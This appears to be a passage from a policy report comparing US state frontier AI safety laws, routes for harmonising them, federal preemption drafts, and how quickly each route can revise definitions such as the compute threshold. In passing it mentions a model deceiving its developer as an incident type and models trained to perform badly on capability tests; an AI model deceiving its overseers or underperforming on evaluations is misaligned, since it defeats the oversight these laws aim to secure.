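A company could try to avoid the duties by keeping a model out of Massachusetts. The state has only about 2% of the US population, so the lost sales would be much smaller than in California. But the bill covers companies based on their computing power and revenue, and its evaluations cover a developer's frontier models in general, so withholding one model while selling others in the state might not be enough. Leaving the state completely would mean losing its universities, hospitals and biotechnology companies as customers, which would probably cost a large developer more than the evaluations.

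#### Duties that stack and duties that conflict

Where the frontier laws differ, a company can usually comply with all of them by meeting the strictest requirement, as with reporting deadlines. A developer that hires evaluators for Massachusetts can still hire an auditor for Illinois, and a single firm might do the annual compliance audits for both states.

Stacking gets harder when states regulate who may do the checking. California will have a registry of evaluators, and Massachusetts would have its own test of financial independence. If an evaluator earned a third of its income from one developer, California might register it while Massachusetts might find it too dependent on that developer. The developer would then have to hire a second evaluator or find one that satisfies both states, and there may be few to choose from.

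A true conflict would be worse. If one state required developers to publish all their results on biological weapons and another banned publishing them, no single practice would satisfy both. The enacted laws do not seem to contain such a conflict. SB 53 and the Massachusetts text reduce the danger by letting developers redact information for security reasons.

It is also hard to say which law is the strictest. The Massachusetts text would require more testing than any enacted law, but it would give developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. A developer that followed the strictest version of every duty would run the Massachusetts evaluations and meet the New York and Illinois deadline. No legislature would have voted for the resulting national standard, and no official would be responsible for making its parts fit together.

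That standard would also be fragile. If only Massachusetts required evaluations, developers could stop doing them everywhere once a court struck down the requirement or the legislature repealed it. Having other states copy the requirement would help even if developers already followed the strictest rule, because courts or legislatures would have to remove it in several states before it disappeared.

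### How far OpenAI and Anthropic still differ

OpenAI has applied Lehane's warning about "policy creep" to the Massachusetts bill. Donnie Fowler, who leads its state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". He compared Illinois's audits to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks.

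In August the company wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers to suggest a requirement like Illinois's and warn of "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Google also opposes the measure. Anthropic and the safety groups Encode and Secure AI Project support it. In a post on X that Ryan quotes, Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

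Fowler's comparison helps explain why supporters want evaluations. An auditor who confirms that a company followed its own framework does not learn whether the model can help someone build a weapon. His worry about delay is more serious, since preparing for several evaluations a year would take up the safety staff's time. But the amendment does not require a developer to delay a release, so any delay would come from the workload or the company's own caution.

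OpenAI has also supported additions that make the state laws less alike. Its proposed changes to SB 53 would give California a duty that New York and Illinois would lack unless they copied it. It backed AB 1405 even though the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that a California-specific audit system could add to fragmentation, which is similar to OpenAI's own complaint about Massachusetts. OpenAI has already accepted Illinois's audits as an improvement, which weakens any argument that California is the right state to update the template because it wrote it.

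OpenAI's position has changed considerably in a year. In 2025, it asked California Governor Newsom to let developers satisfy state law through federal and international frameworks (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). By September 2026, it supported outside audits in Illinois, rules for auditors in California and mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic also backed the Illinois audits and wants a federal law.

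OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about whether a state should require outside experts to judge how dangerous a model is. OpenAI wants states to check that developers keep their commitments, and would leave highly technical reviews to the federal government. Anthropic also wants Congress to require independent tests, but supports letting Massachusetts require them first.

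## The case that agreement among states is not enough

OpenAI and Anthropic treat state laws as a useful step towards a national one. Some other supporters of a national law think states shouldn't regulate frontier models at all, even if every state passed an identical law. They argue that a few large states would set policy for the whole country, that state rules on model development burden interstate commerce, and that state officials can't judge the risks.

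The best-known versions of these arguments date from September 2025, in the weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. They were mostly aimed at stricter bills, such as New York's original RAISE Act, so some of their points don't fit the laws that states ended up with.

### Large states would set policy for everyone

In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation." He argued that states can't serve as laboratories for policy when one or two of them impose their standard on companies everywhere. He cited the law professor Dan Burk, who made the same point about the internet in 1997, that a state can't try lighter rules if companies follow the strictest state's rules nationwide.

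Frazier (2025) made a similar argument at the same hearing, in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, based on the equality of the states. He noted that Virginia had about 20% of the country's population at the founding but no more authority over national matters than Delaware. People in other states can't vote for California's legislators, so they have not consented to rules that those legislators in effect make for them.

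Illinois lawmakers welcomed the prospect of three large states setting a national standard. Thierer and Frazier object to large states setting policy for the rest of the country, and closer agreement among those states makes the problem worse. A Texan who dislikes California's rules has even less chance of avoiding them once New York and Illinois adopt them too.

A uniform act comes closest to answering this objection, since every state has a vote on the text. But if only the three frontier states enacted it, Texans would still be affected by it. A compact that weighted votes by population, as the tax compact did, would give small states less influence. Copying a statute gives other states no formal say.

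How much this matters depends on what the laws require. Frazier mainly worries that state rules will delay the best AI models or keep them from Americans altogether. The three enacted laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents, and a Texan loses little when a company publishes its safety framework. The objection was stronger against New York's original bill, whose ban on unsafe releases could have kept a model from everyone.

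### State rules burden interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer that this power also limits what states can do, even when Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the *dormant Commerce Clause*. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) argues that state laws on model development risk exceeding it. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote the paper for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

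On their account, the doctrine has three parts. A state can't favour its own businesses over those from elsewhere, which few AI bills do. It can't place a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits, a test courts call *Pike balancing*. And it can't control conduct entirely outside its borders.

Matching laws would not resolve the last two. If New York regulates how a company in Seattle trains its models, it is regulating conduct outside its borders, whether or not Illinois has the same rule.

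The biggest obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement. Farmers in other states produce almost all the pork that Californians eat. But producers could follow California's rules everywhere, keep a separate operation for California, or stop selling there, and they could pass at least some of the cost on to customers. The Court also refused to invalidate a law merely because it had effects in other states.

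Perault and Ramaswamy point out that six of the nine justices wanted to keep the Pike test. Four of those six dissented, citing a cost increase of 9.2%, or roughly $290 million to $348 million in total, and effects on farmers who might not sell in California.

Frazier thinks AI differs from pork because "a pig is a pig", while a model trained under one state's rules differs from a model trained under another's. A laboratory can't realistically do 50 training runs that each last months. Perault and Ramaswamy add that a developer can't reliably keep its models out of one state, and can't do so at all if anyone can download them. Many people also use AI models for free, so developers have no price to raise for those users.

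These differences are real but matter little for disclosure rules. SB 53 doesn't specify how to train a model, so one training run can satisfy all three states. A developer that can't leave a state or split its operations can still comply everywhere at little cost. SB 53 would probably survive a challenge based on the cost of writing a safety framework, since a 9.2% cost increase wasn't enough to defeat the pork law.

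The argument would be stronger against rules that govern training, such as the monitoring duty that OpenAI wants California to add. California would still have a good defense, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there and the state would largely be regulating conduct inside its own borders. New York and Illinois would lack that defense if they copied the duty, so their laws would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than California's.

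A court would also have to weigh the benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy doubt that procedural rules make anyone safer, because a malicious developer could complete all the paperwork and still release something harmful. There is little evidence either way so far. A copy of SB 53 would add fewer benefits than the original, but also less cost.

#### How a shared text affects lawsuits

Colorado shows how quickly a state can back down when its AI law is challenged in court. Its law dealt with discrimination by AI systems, not catastrophic risk. Musk's company xAI sued to block it on 9 April 2026, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked enforcement three days after that, and legislators moved to replace the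 law with a narrower one. Because the state had already backed down, the case is weak evidence of how a contested one would end.

Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, notes that a lawsuit can challenge only one state's law at a time. States with matching laws would lose some of the protection this gives them, because a ruling against one state would give judges elsewhere a reason to strike down the same text. The same is true of free-speech challenges, which may be the greater danger for transparency laws. Perault and Ramaswamy cite federal appeals court decisions holding that comparable disclosure rules for social media companies violated the First Amendment.

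Only a compact with Congress's consent would fully avoid the Commerce Clause objection, since Congress can authorize state rules that the clause would otherwise forbid.

### State officials lack expertise and classified intelligence

Thierer wants Congress to give responsibility for frontier model safety to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US Commerce Department body that tests AI models. He argues that state officials have neither the technical expertise nor the classified intelligence to do the job. Frazier says AI has made biological weapons easier to create while defences have lagged, and that responding is a task for the whole nation.

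Suppose a developer reports that its model can help with one difficult step in making a pathogen. The danger depends partly on whether anyone trying to make the pathogen is stuck on that step. An intelligence agency might know, but a state emergency office almost certainly wouldn't.

Agreement among states solves only part of this problem. A compact's joint staff could supply some of the missing expertise, and any shared text would save states from writing their own technical definitions. But adopting the same text would not give states any more access to classified intelligence.

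This seems the best of the three objections, though it applies more to some duties than others. The enacted laws leave most of the judging to developers. A state can receive an incident report and pass it to federal officials without being able to evaluate it fully. The objection is stronger against the Massachusetts measure, because many of its evaluators would have to judge models without classified intelligence.

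### What state officials concede

Many state officials agree that states can't regulate AI alone. On 24 September 2026, attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to demand "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols" for AI. ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI* (2026) counts 23 states, plus the District of Columbia and American Samoa, although its list of signatories names 24, including California, New York and Illinois.

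The attorneys general said they were using existing state laws to hold frontier companies accountable, but that federal oversight was urgently needed to prevent future disasters. They cited the Hugging Face attack. They also asked for international cooperation to pace the development of AI, and states could not secure that cooperation through a uniform act or compact.

But asking Congress to act is different from asking it to override state law. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to reject a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

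The governors have taken a similar position. On 1 October 2026, Maryland's Wes Moore, a Democrat who chairs the National Governors Association, announced a bipartisan group on AI. ABC News' *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (2026) reports him saying that governors "cannot just sit on our hands" while the White House and Congress failed to lead. The group became the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance. Moore leads it with Mike Braun of Indiana, Josh Stein of North Carolina and Spencer Cox of Utah.

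The governors' principles, published on 22 November, give the federal government responsibility for national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI. According to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026), states would protect their residents and govern how people and organizations use AI. The governors also want independent safety reviews of advanced models, reports of serious incidents, and state and federal rules that don't duplicate or contradict each other.

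Read literally, this division assigns the subject of SB 53 to the federal government. That is a large concession, though none of the council's four leaders governs a state with a frontier AI law. They still urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws, and the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) names consistency across state frameworks as one of the principles' aims. The governors apparently expect states to keep legislating for now.

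Thierer also quoted Democratic governors who worried about a patchwork of state laws, including New York's Kathy Hochul and Connecticut's Ned Lamont. Both have since signed laws that deal with frontier AI. Hochul responded by insisting that New York's law follow California's, so her worry supports alignment among states at least as well as it supports federal control.

### Congress has not acted, but it has a text to copy

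Supporters of state laws can reply that the choice in 2026 is between state rules and no binding rules. Jung wants a federal standard, but concluded in June that gridlock in Congress had left the states in charge. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

The White House has done more without Congress. Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary accord on safety reviews in the autumn, and the president's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Neither the accord nor the instruction gives the public a lasting legal right to information, as a statute can.

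State laws can also give Congress something to copy. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft uses the same computing threshold as the three state laws, requires the same kinds of public documents, and adopts California's deadlines for reporting incidents.

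The draft also departs from the states' text. Its definition of a critical safety incident doesn't require actual harm, which closes a gap in SB 53, but it omits cases where a model deceives its developer. The draft would require large developers to have a licensed independent body check their compliance and handling of catastrophic risk within a year, and every six months after that.

It is hard to know how much the agreement among states mattered, since the drafters could have copied SB 53 even if no other state had. But if three states had had three different systems, the drafters would have had to choose among them. The draft would also have suspended much of the state law it copied.

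### What the federal proposals would leave of each route

For three years, the draft would bar states from enacting, keeping or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. It is one of several 2026 proposals that differ widely in how they treat state law. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes the framework for legislation that the White House published in March. Jung covers a draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, and Hashim and colleagues compare three newer bills.

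| Proposal | What it would do to state frontier laws | What it would leave of the three routes |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Keep states from regulating AI development | Agreements on how people use AI, but little on frontier transparency |
| Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act draft, March | Override state laws that conflict with it | Any part of a shared text that doesn't conflict |
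| Great American AI Act draft, June | Suspend laws specifically on model development for three years | Rules on released models, and a chance to return to the rest later |
| SAFE AI Act draft, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act, autumn | Leave stronger state laws in place | All three routes, mainly for duties beyond the federal ones |

Preemption depends mainly on what a state law regulates, so a uniform act would get no more protection than a copied statute. A compact without Congress's consent is also ordinary state law for this purpose. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the Great American AI Act to affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most. Some of their provisions might survive, because the draft would not preempt laws on offering or using AI after deployment. A court might put reports of incidents involving released models in that category, but safety frameworks and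 summaries of internal use look much more like rules on development.

The three-year limit would affect the routes differently. The Uniform Law Commission needs about that long to study and draft an act, so it could have a text ready when the ban lapsed. A compact commission would lose its power to set rules for developers, but it could still lend technical staff to state attorneys general, who could seek injunctions under the federal law. Existing state laws would lose the most, and states might have to fight over whether the statutes came back into force automatically.

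In July, Obernolte and Trahan put the draft's audit and reporting rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor.

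The revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Copying SB 53 would then achieve little, because federal law would already require more. States would mainly have reason to legislate if they wanted to go further than federal law, and a uniform act or compact could help them do so consistently. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, leaving a gap until then.

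Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass the Great American AI Act before the end of the year (Charles 2026, *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*). Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Trahan's change of position suggests a bill suspending state laws will then be harder to pass.

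## How fast each route can pass a law and then change it

Congress could pass its own frontier AI law before some state routes produce anything. New York rewrote its law to follow SB 53 in under six months, while the Uniform Law Commission usually takes years to write an act. Speed also matters after a law passes, because AI changes quickly and states will need to revise whatever they agree on.

### Five timetables

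Four earlier projects give a rough idea of how long each route takes:

- the Uniform Law Commission's 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, which deal with owning, selling and borrowing against digital assets such as Bitcoin
- the insurance compact, whose commission approves life insurance and similar products for its members
- the Money Transmission Modernization Act, a model law for payment apps and other companies that move customers' money, from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators
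- a 2023 bulletin on insurers' use of AI, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC).

The table compares them with the SB 53 laws. A majority means 26 states.

| Project | Drafting starts | Final text | First state | Third state | Majority of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial code amendments | 2019 | July 2022 | 20 March 2023 | By 1 May 2023 | Between October 2024 and December 2025 |
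| Insurance compact | Before 2004 | 2004 or earlier | 2004 or earlier | By June 2006 | By June 2006 |
| Money Transmission Modernization Act | 2019 or earlier | 9 August 2021 | 20 May 2022 | By 4 May 2023 | By 30 October 2024, counting partial versions |
| Insurance AI bulletin | 2023 or earlier | 4 December 2023 | 1 February 2024 | 23 February 2024 | Not by 1 May 2026 (24 states) |
| SB 53 and its copies | After September 2024 | September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 6 July 2026 | Not reached (three states) |

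SB 53 and the commercial code amendments each took nine to ten months from final text to reach a third state. Copying saved time mainly on drafting. A committee worked on the commercial code amendments from 2019, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *A Summary of the 2022 Amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code* (2022). It presented a first draft in July 2021 and worked with more than 300 observers (Transactional Lawyer, 2022). The Uniform Law Commission (2022) announced its approval of the amendments a year after that first draft. California passed SB 53 within a year of the governor's veto of SB 1047, though the drafters could build on that earlier bill.

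Copying looks much faster if the test is how soon California, New York and Illinois all act. The SB 53 pattern reached all three states in nine months. California and Illinois had enacted the commercial code amendments by October 2024, when Kane Russell Coleman Logan's *Whoa, We're Half-Way There* (2024) counted 25 enacting states. New York's governor did not sign them until 5 December 2025, according to Equipment Finance News, almost three and a half years after the Commission's vote. On money transmission, Illinois has passed the full model law and California parts of it, while New York does not appear in CSBS's *2022-2026 Money Transmission Modernization Act Proposed and Enacted Legislation* (2026). But this comparison is partly circular, since these three count as the frontier states only because they passed laws on the SB 53 pattern.

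The date by which a majority of states had adopted the model money transmission law depends on whether partial enactments count. CSBS (2024) reported that 26 states had enacted all or part of the model by 30 October 2024. Carroll, Grimaldi and Wicker (2025), in *Massachusetts Adopts the Model Money Transmission Modernization Act, Joining 25 Other States*, counted Massachusetts as the 26th in January 2025. CSBS's list shows that only about 22 states had enacted the full model by the end of that year.

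The insurance compact also needed time to begin operating after a majority of states had joined. Colorado passed its statute in 2004, 26 states had joined by June 2006, and the commission's count of approved products starts in June 2007. A frontier AI compact could start with three members, but it too would have to hire staff and find funding before it could receive reports.

### What sets the pace

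States adopted the insurance bulletin fastest because no legislature had to vote on it. An insurance commissioner can issue a bulletin under existing law, and those in Alaska, New Hampshire and Nevada did so within twelve weeks of the final text. Twenty states had adopted it by the end of 2024, according to the adoption list from NAIC (2026).

Adoption then slowed. Only four more states issued the bulletin between January 2025 and May 2026, for a total of 24 states in 29 months. The commercial code amendments, which needed a vote in every legislature, reached 25 states in 27 months. The bulletin spread quickly at first because it did not need a legislative vote, but it did not reach more states than the amendments. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own insurance AI rules.

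Other states could not have adopted SB 53's requirements by bulletin. Regulators use bulletins to explain how they apply existing duties, and before SB 53 no state statute required AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

**Session calendars.** Most legislatures work mainly in the first half of the year. The Uniform Law Commission votes on new acts in July, so states usually can't pass one for at least six months. North Dakota was the first state to enact the full commercial code amendments, on 20 March 2023, according to CSC's *Article 9 and lien-related legislation* (2023).

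North Dakota, Texas and Nevada hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. CSBS finished its model law in August 2021, so these states could not take it up in a regular session until 2023, when all three passed it. Cooley's *Model Money Transmission Modernization Act* (2023) counts two states that acted on the model in 2022 and 12 in 2023. New York could follow SB 53 quickly because its legislature had already passed a frontier AI bill that was awaiting the governor's decision.

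Payment companies had good reason to want the same law in every state. When CSBS released the model law, it said that the number of payment companies operating nationwide had doubled since 2015 and that an industry panel had helped identify the problems the model should fix. Even so, CSBS (2026) counted only 31 states with all or part of the law in November 2026, more than five years after its release.

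CSBS also reports that companies licensed in at least one of those states handle 99% of reported money transmission. A company licensed in Texas counts towards that figure even if most of its customers live in New York, so the share of transfers made under the model law may be lower. Similarly, all the largest frontier developers already have to comply with SB 53, wherever their customers are.

A state that already regulates a subject has to replace its statute or fit new provisions into it. Arizona replaced almost all of its money transmission law with one based on the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) model, and its governor signed the new law on 20 May 2022. West Virginia had added large parts of the model to its existing law a few months earlier. Cooley's *Arizona Embraces CSBS Model Money Transmission Law* (2022) warned that until a "critical mass" of states joined, companies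 might just have one more legal regime to manage. A uniform act on frontier AI would create the same problem for several years if states adopted it slowly.

Legislatures also have reason to leave a new law alone for a while. Two of the three frontier laws are not yet in force, and legislators who fought over them may not want to reopen the debate just to match the wording of other states' laws.

### The dispute over central bank digital currency

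The commercial code amendments met political opposition despite broad support from lawyers and bankers. South Dakota's legislature passed them in early 2023 as House Bill 1193, and Governor Kristi Noem vetoed the bill on 9 March.

Noem (2023) objected to the bill's definition of money, which excluded Bitcoin but included any *central bank digital currency*, a digital form of a national currency issued by the country's central bank. The United States had no such currency, and Noem feared the bill would make it easier for the federal government to introduce one, which might then become "the only viable digital currency". She also saw no need to hurry, because the original Code had taken 20 years to reach every state, and she wanted other states to experiment first.

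Her legal reasoning was doubtful. DLA Piper's *Action on 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code* (2023) explains that the Code already defined money as something a government has authorized or adopted. That definition excluded Bitcoin and would have included a central bank's digital currency.

The amendments would have made Bitcoin easier to use. Suppose Ann borrows money against her bitcoin and then pays Bob with it. Under the old rules, Ann's lender could still have a claim on the bitcoin after Bob received it. The amendments let Bob take it free of that claim, so DLA Piper concluded that the veto hurt the private currencies Noem wanted to protect. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took the worries about central bank currencies seriously but found the amendments "far more benign" than they might appear.

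South Dakota's House failed to override the veto in a 37–30 vote (Fortune, 2023). Supporters had to wait until the next session, in early 2024, when they returned with a version that met Governor Noem's objections and had her office's support, according to SDPB's *Uniform Commercial Code updates pass House committee* (2024). By that October, South Dakota was among the 25 states that had adopted the amendments. North Dakota's governor had signed them 11 days after Noem's veto, so the dispute put South Dakota about a year behind its neighbour.

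It is harder to tell how much the dispute slowed adoption in the rest of the country. The commercial code amendments helped prompt bills in several states to ban or restrict central bank digital currencies, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Ledger Insights counted three states that had passed such laws (Indiana, Florida and Alabama) and at least ten more with bills. But Indiana and Alabama had also enacted the amendments by October 2024.

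A frontier AI act would be more likely to face this kind of fight than the commercial code was. Few people had strong opinions about the code before the currency dispute, but the White House opposed Utah's frontier AI bill before the state Senate could vote on it.

### Changing a text that states already share

The 2022 amendments, which revised a uniform act, show how slow revision can be. Drafting began in 2019, and more than a dozen states had still not acted at the end of 2025. New York's version took effect on 3 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Enactment of the Digital Assets Amendments*.

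In the meantime, the Code's sponsors can act through a standing editorial board, which publishes commentaries on how to interpret the Code and discourages states from making their own changes, according to the American Law Institute's *Uniform Commercial Code*. A commentary can settle what an unclear provision means, but it can't replace a clear number that many people think is wrong.

States that copy a law can revise it sooner, though not necessarily together. CSBS's model law requires licences for payroll processors, companies that collect wages from an employer and pay them to its staff. Some legislatures decided this went too far. Minnesota exempted payroll processors in 2024 and Nevada in 2025, while Iowa passed a more limited exemption in 2024. Nebraska took up an exemption for small firms in 2026, and Maryland considered one for firms that act as the employer's agent. Each legislature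 moved quickly once it saw the problem, but after three years of sessions the states still had different rules.

Regulators can sometimes update a shared law through guidance, without legislatures having to amend it. In spring 2026 CSBS issued guidance on how stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency, count towards the net worth that a money transmitter must hold. FS Vector's *CSBS Issues MTMA Guidance on Stablecoins and ROU Leases* (2026) reports that the guidance took effect immediately and applies in every state that has adopted all or part of the act. CSBS had set up a process for such questions because examiners in different states were applying the law differently. The same approach would suit the definition of an incident in the frontier AI laws, because the open question there is what the words mean.

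A compact commission can also change the rules themselves. The insurance commission approved its exception for Colorado's ban on rates based on sex at a single meeting in August 2026. This is the quickest revision method that binds many states at once. It also gives an outside body a power that normally belongs to a legislature, and Colorado's highest court has ruled on the limits of that delegation.

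### Amica v. Wertz and the limits on delegation

The Colorado Supreme Court's *Amica Life Insurance Company v. Wertz* (2020) concerned a $500,000 life insurance policy that Amica issued to Martin Fisher in January 2014, with Michael Wertz as the beneficiary. Fisher died by suicide in March 2015, about 14 months later.

The policy let Amica refuse payment if Fisher died by suicide within two years, an exclusion the insurance compact's standards allowed. A Colorado statute limited such exclusions to the first year. Amica relied on the compact's standard and refused to pay, and Wertz relied on the statute.

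A federal trial court ruled for Amica in 2018, "to its surprise", it wrote. Wertz appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether the state's legislature could give the commission power to approve policies under a standard that differed from state law.

The Colorado justices answered no on 27 April 2020. Under the state's constitution, only the legislature can make law. It can let an agency fill in details or determine facts if it sets standards and safeguards. But it can't let an agency override a statute, and the justices saw no reason to treat an interstate commission differently.

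Two of the court's earlier cases help show what a legislature can delegate. In one, a statute made it a crime to bring contraband into a jail but let the head of the jail decide what counted as contraband. The court struck it down because an official was in effect defining the crime. In the other, the legislature let the highway department set different speed limits for certain vehicles if it first studied the traffic and found that the existing limit was not reasonable or safe. The court upheld that law because the legislature had decided the policy and the department was applying it to the facts.

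The court rejected Amica's argument that Colorado had kept control because it could opt out of any standard. It doubted that the opt-out worked if a standard took effect while the legislature was out of session. Even if it did, the opt-out applied only to the future, so the improper standard would remain law until the legislature acted. It also made no difference that Colorado's insurance commissioner sat on the commission and could have voted for the standard.

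Congress's consent would have changed the result, because it gives a compact the force of federal law, but Congress had not approved this one.

Lawyers disagreed about the decision. Squire Patton Boggs' *Interstate Insurance Compact Dealt Blow in Colorado Decision* (2020) called it a "stunning setback for state insurance regulation". In Folker's *Supreme Court Issues Life Insurance Opinion* (2020), Timothy Garvey, who represented Colorado's trial lawyers in the case, said he was proud that all seven justices had defended the state's protections for policyholders.

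The damage to the compact seems to have been limited. The commission still approves products for almost every state, and Colorado is still a member. The court ruled only on standards that conflict with a statute and expressed no opinion on other kinds of compact. Most of the commission's standards presumably don't conflict with Colorado's statutes. But the ruling makes it risky to rely on a compact commission for the changes that matter most, those that replace provisions a legislature has enacted.

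### Adopting a standard as it stands, or as it may become

A state that adopts another's text by reference faces a similar problem. Suppose New York enacted "the definition of a frontier model in SB 53 as of 1 January 2027". Its legislators could read that definition before they voted, and courts generally accept references to a fixed text. If California changed its definition in 2028, New York would keep the old one until its own legislature voted to change it.

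New York could instead adopt California's definition "as amended from time to time". The two definitions would then always match, but California's legislators would be writing part of New York's law. Courts in many states reject or limit such clauses for much the same reason that Colorado's court rejected the suicide standard. New York voters could also object that they can't vote California's legislators out of office.

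States can avoid this by having one of their own officials approve each new version. The frontier laws already do so for federal incident-reporting regimes, which count only once the state has designated them. A state could do the same with an outside definition by letting an agency decide whether to adopt each update, within limits the legislature sets. The definitions would no longer match automatically, but an agency can usually act in months without waiting for a legislative session.

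### What the frontier laws let agencies change

The frontier laws give agencies little power over who is covered. Before passing SB 53, California's legislature removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General adjust coverage, and the Department of Technology can only recommend changes in its yearly review. If the legislature accepted one of the first recommendations during 2027, the change would normally take effect in January 2028.

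Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that early decisions, including which companies to cover, will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

New York can add reporting requirements by regulation, without passing a new law. The state's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the RAISE Act, and in November 2026 the state opened the portal where large developers must register by 1 January, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). If a new kind of incident appeared in February, DIGIT could start writing a rule that month, while California would need a bill.

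New York's computing threshold is in the statute, so a regulation that replaced it would probably fail for the reason given in *Amica*. Courts generally don't let an agency contradict the law that created it. Like California's department, DIGIT and the Illinois agencies make recommendations on definitions.

### Worked example: replacing the 10^26 threshold

All three laws define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. Developers can estimate that amount before training begins, and it is fairly easy to check, but it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. As training methods improve, developers can produce equally capable models with fewer operations, so some dangerous models may fall below the 10^26 threshold. The threshold could also come to cover models that are no longer among the most capable.

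Suppose that on 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology recommends defining frontier models by capability instead. A model would qualify if it could break into a realistic test network without human help, as measured by an approved set of tests. The revenue threshold for large developers would stay the same.

The table estimates when California, New York and Illinois could all be using the new definition. Its estimates for the uniform act and the compact assume that all three states have already joined, although neither the act nor the compact exists today.

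| Route | What has to happen | Earliest likely date |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copying | California amends SB 53 in 2027, and the other two follow in their 2028 sessions | Mid-2028 |
| Uniform act | The Uniform Law Commission considers an amendment at two annual meetings, then three legislatures pass it | 2029, or about 2033 at the pace of the digital-asset amendments |
| Compact with the threshold in its text | Three legislatures pass the same amendment | Mid-2028 |
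| Compact whose commission sets the threshold | The commission proposes a rule, votes on it and waits 90 days for objections | Late 2027 |
| Agency rules | Three legislatures authorize their agencies to set the threshold, then the agencies adopt the same test | Late 2028 for the first change, then a few months for each later one |

A uniform act would take longer still if the Commission started from scratch. It would need a year of study and two annual meetings, so it would be very unlikely to approve a text before July 2029, and the first legislatures would vote on it in 2030.

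If New York and Illinois had to copy California's new definition into their own laws, they would keep the old one for some months after California changed. A model trained with 10^25 operations that passed the hacking test would then count as a frontier model only in California, while a model trained with 10^26 operations that failed it would count as one only in New York and Illinois. A cautious developer would comply for both models everywhere, so the public would lose little during the gap. The larger danger is that New York or Illinois would never adopt the new definition, or would choose a different test.

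The compact commission looks fastest, but *Amica* shows that a court could refuse to enforce a commission rule that overrides a state statute. If New York's statute still defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a commission rule that used a hacking test instead would override it. Letting members reject the rule within 90 days might not solve the problem, since a similar opt-out did not persuade Colorado's court. Courts in New York, California and Illinois apply their own constitutions and could be more lenient, but the states would be unwise to depend on that.

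Drafters could reduce the risk by leaving the number out of the statutes. Each legislature would decide to cover models able to cause catastrophic harm through cyberattacks or weapons, and the commission would choose tests to identify them. Before changing a test, the commission would have to publish evidence that it missed dangerous models or caught harmless ones. This arrangement is much closer to the highway department's speed limits than to the jail's list of contraband.

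Such a power is needed more with a capability measure than with a computing threshold. A legislature can leave a threshold of 10^26 operations in a statute for years. A capability test loses its value once ordinary models pass it, or once developers learn to train models to do badly on it. Someone therefore has to keep replacing the tests, possibly more than once a year, and legislatures are unlikely to vote that often.

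A capability measure would also change when developers learn that the law covers them. SB 53 applies to anyone who has begun to train a model above the threshold, so its duties can start before the model is finished, but a developer can't run a hacking test until the model has been trained. The states might therefore keep the 10^26 threshold as an early trigger and add the test to catch smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. This would also be easier to pass than replacing the threshold, because legislators could keep their existing definitions.

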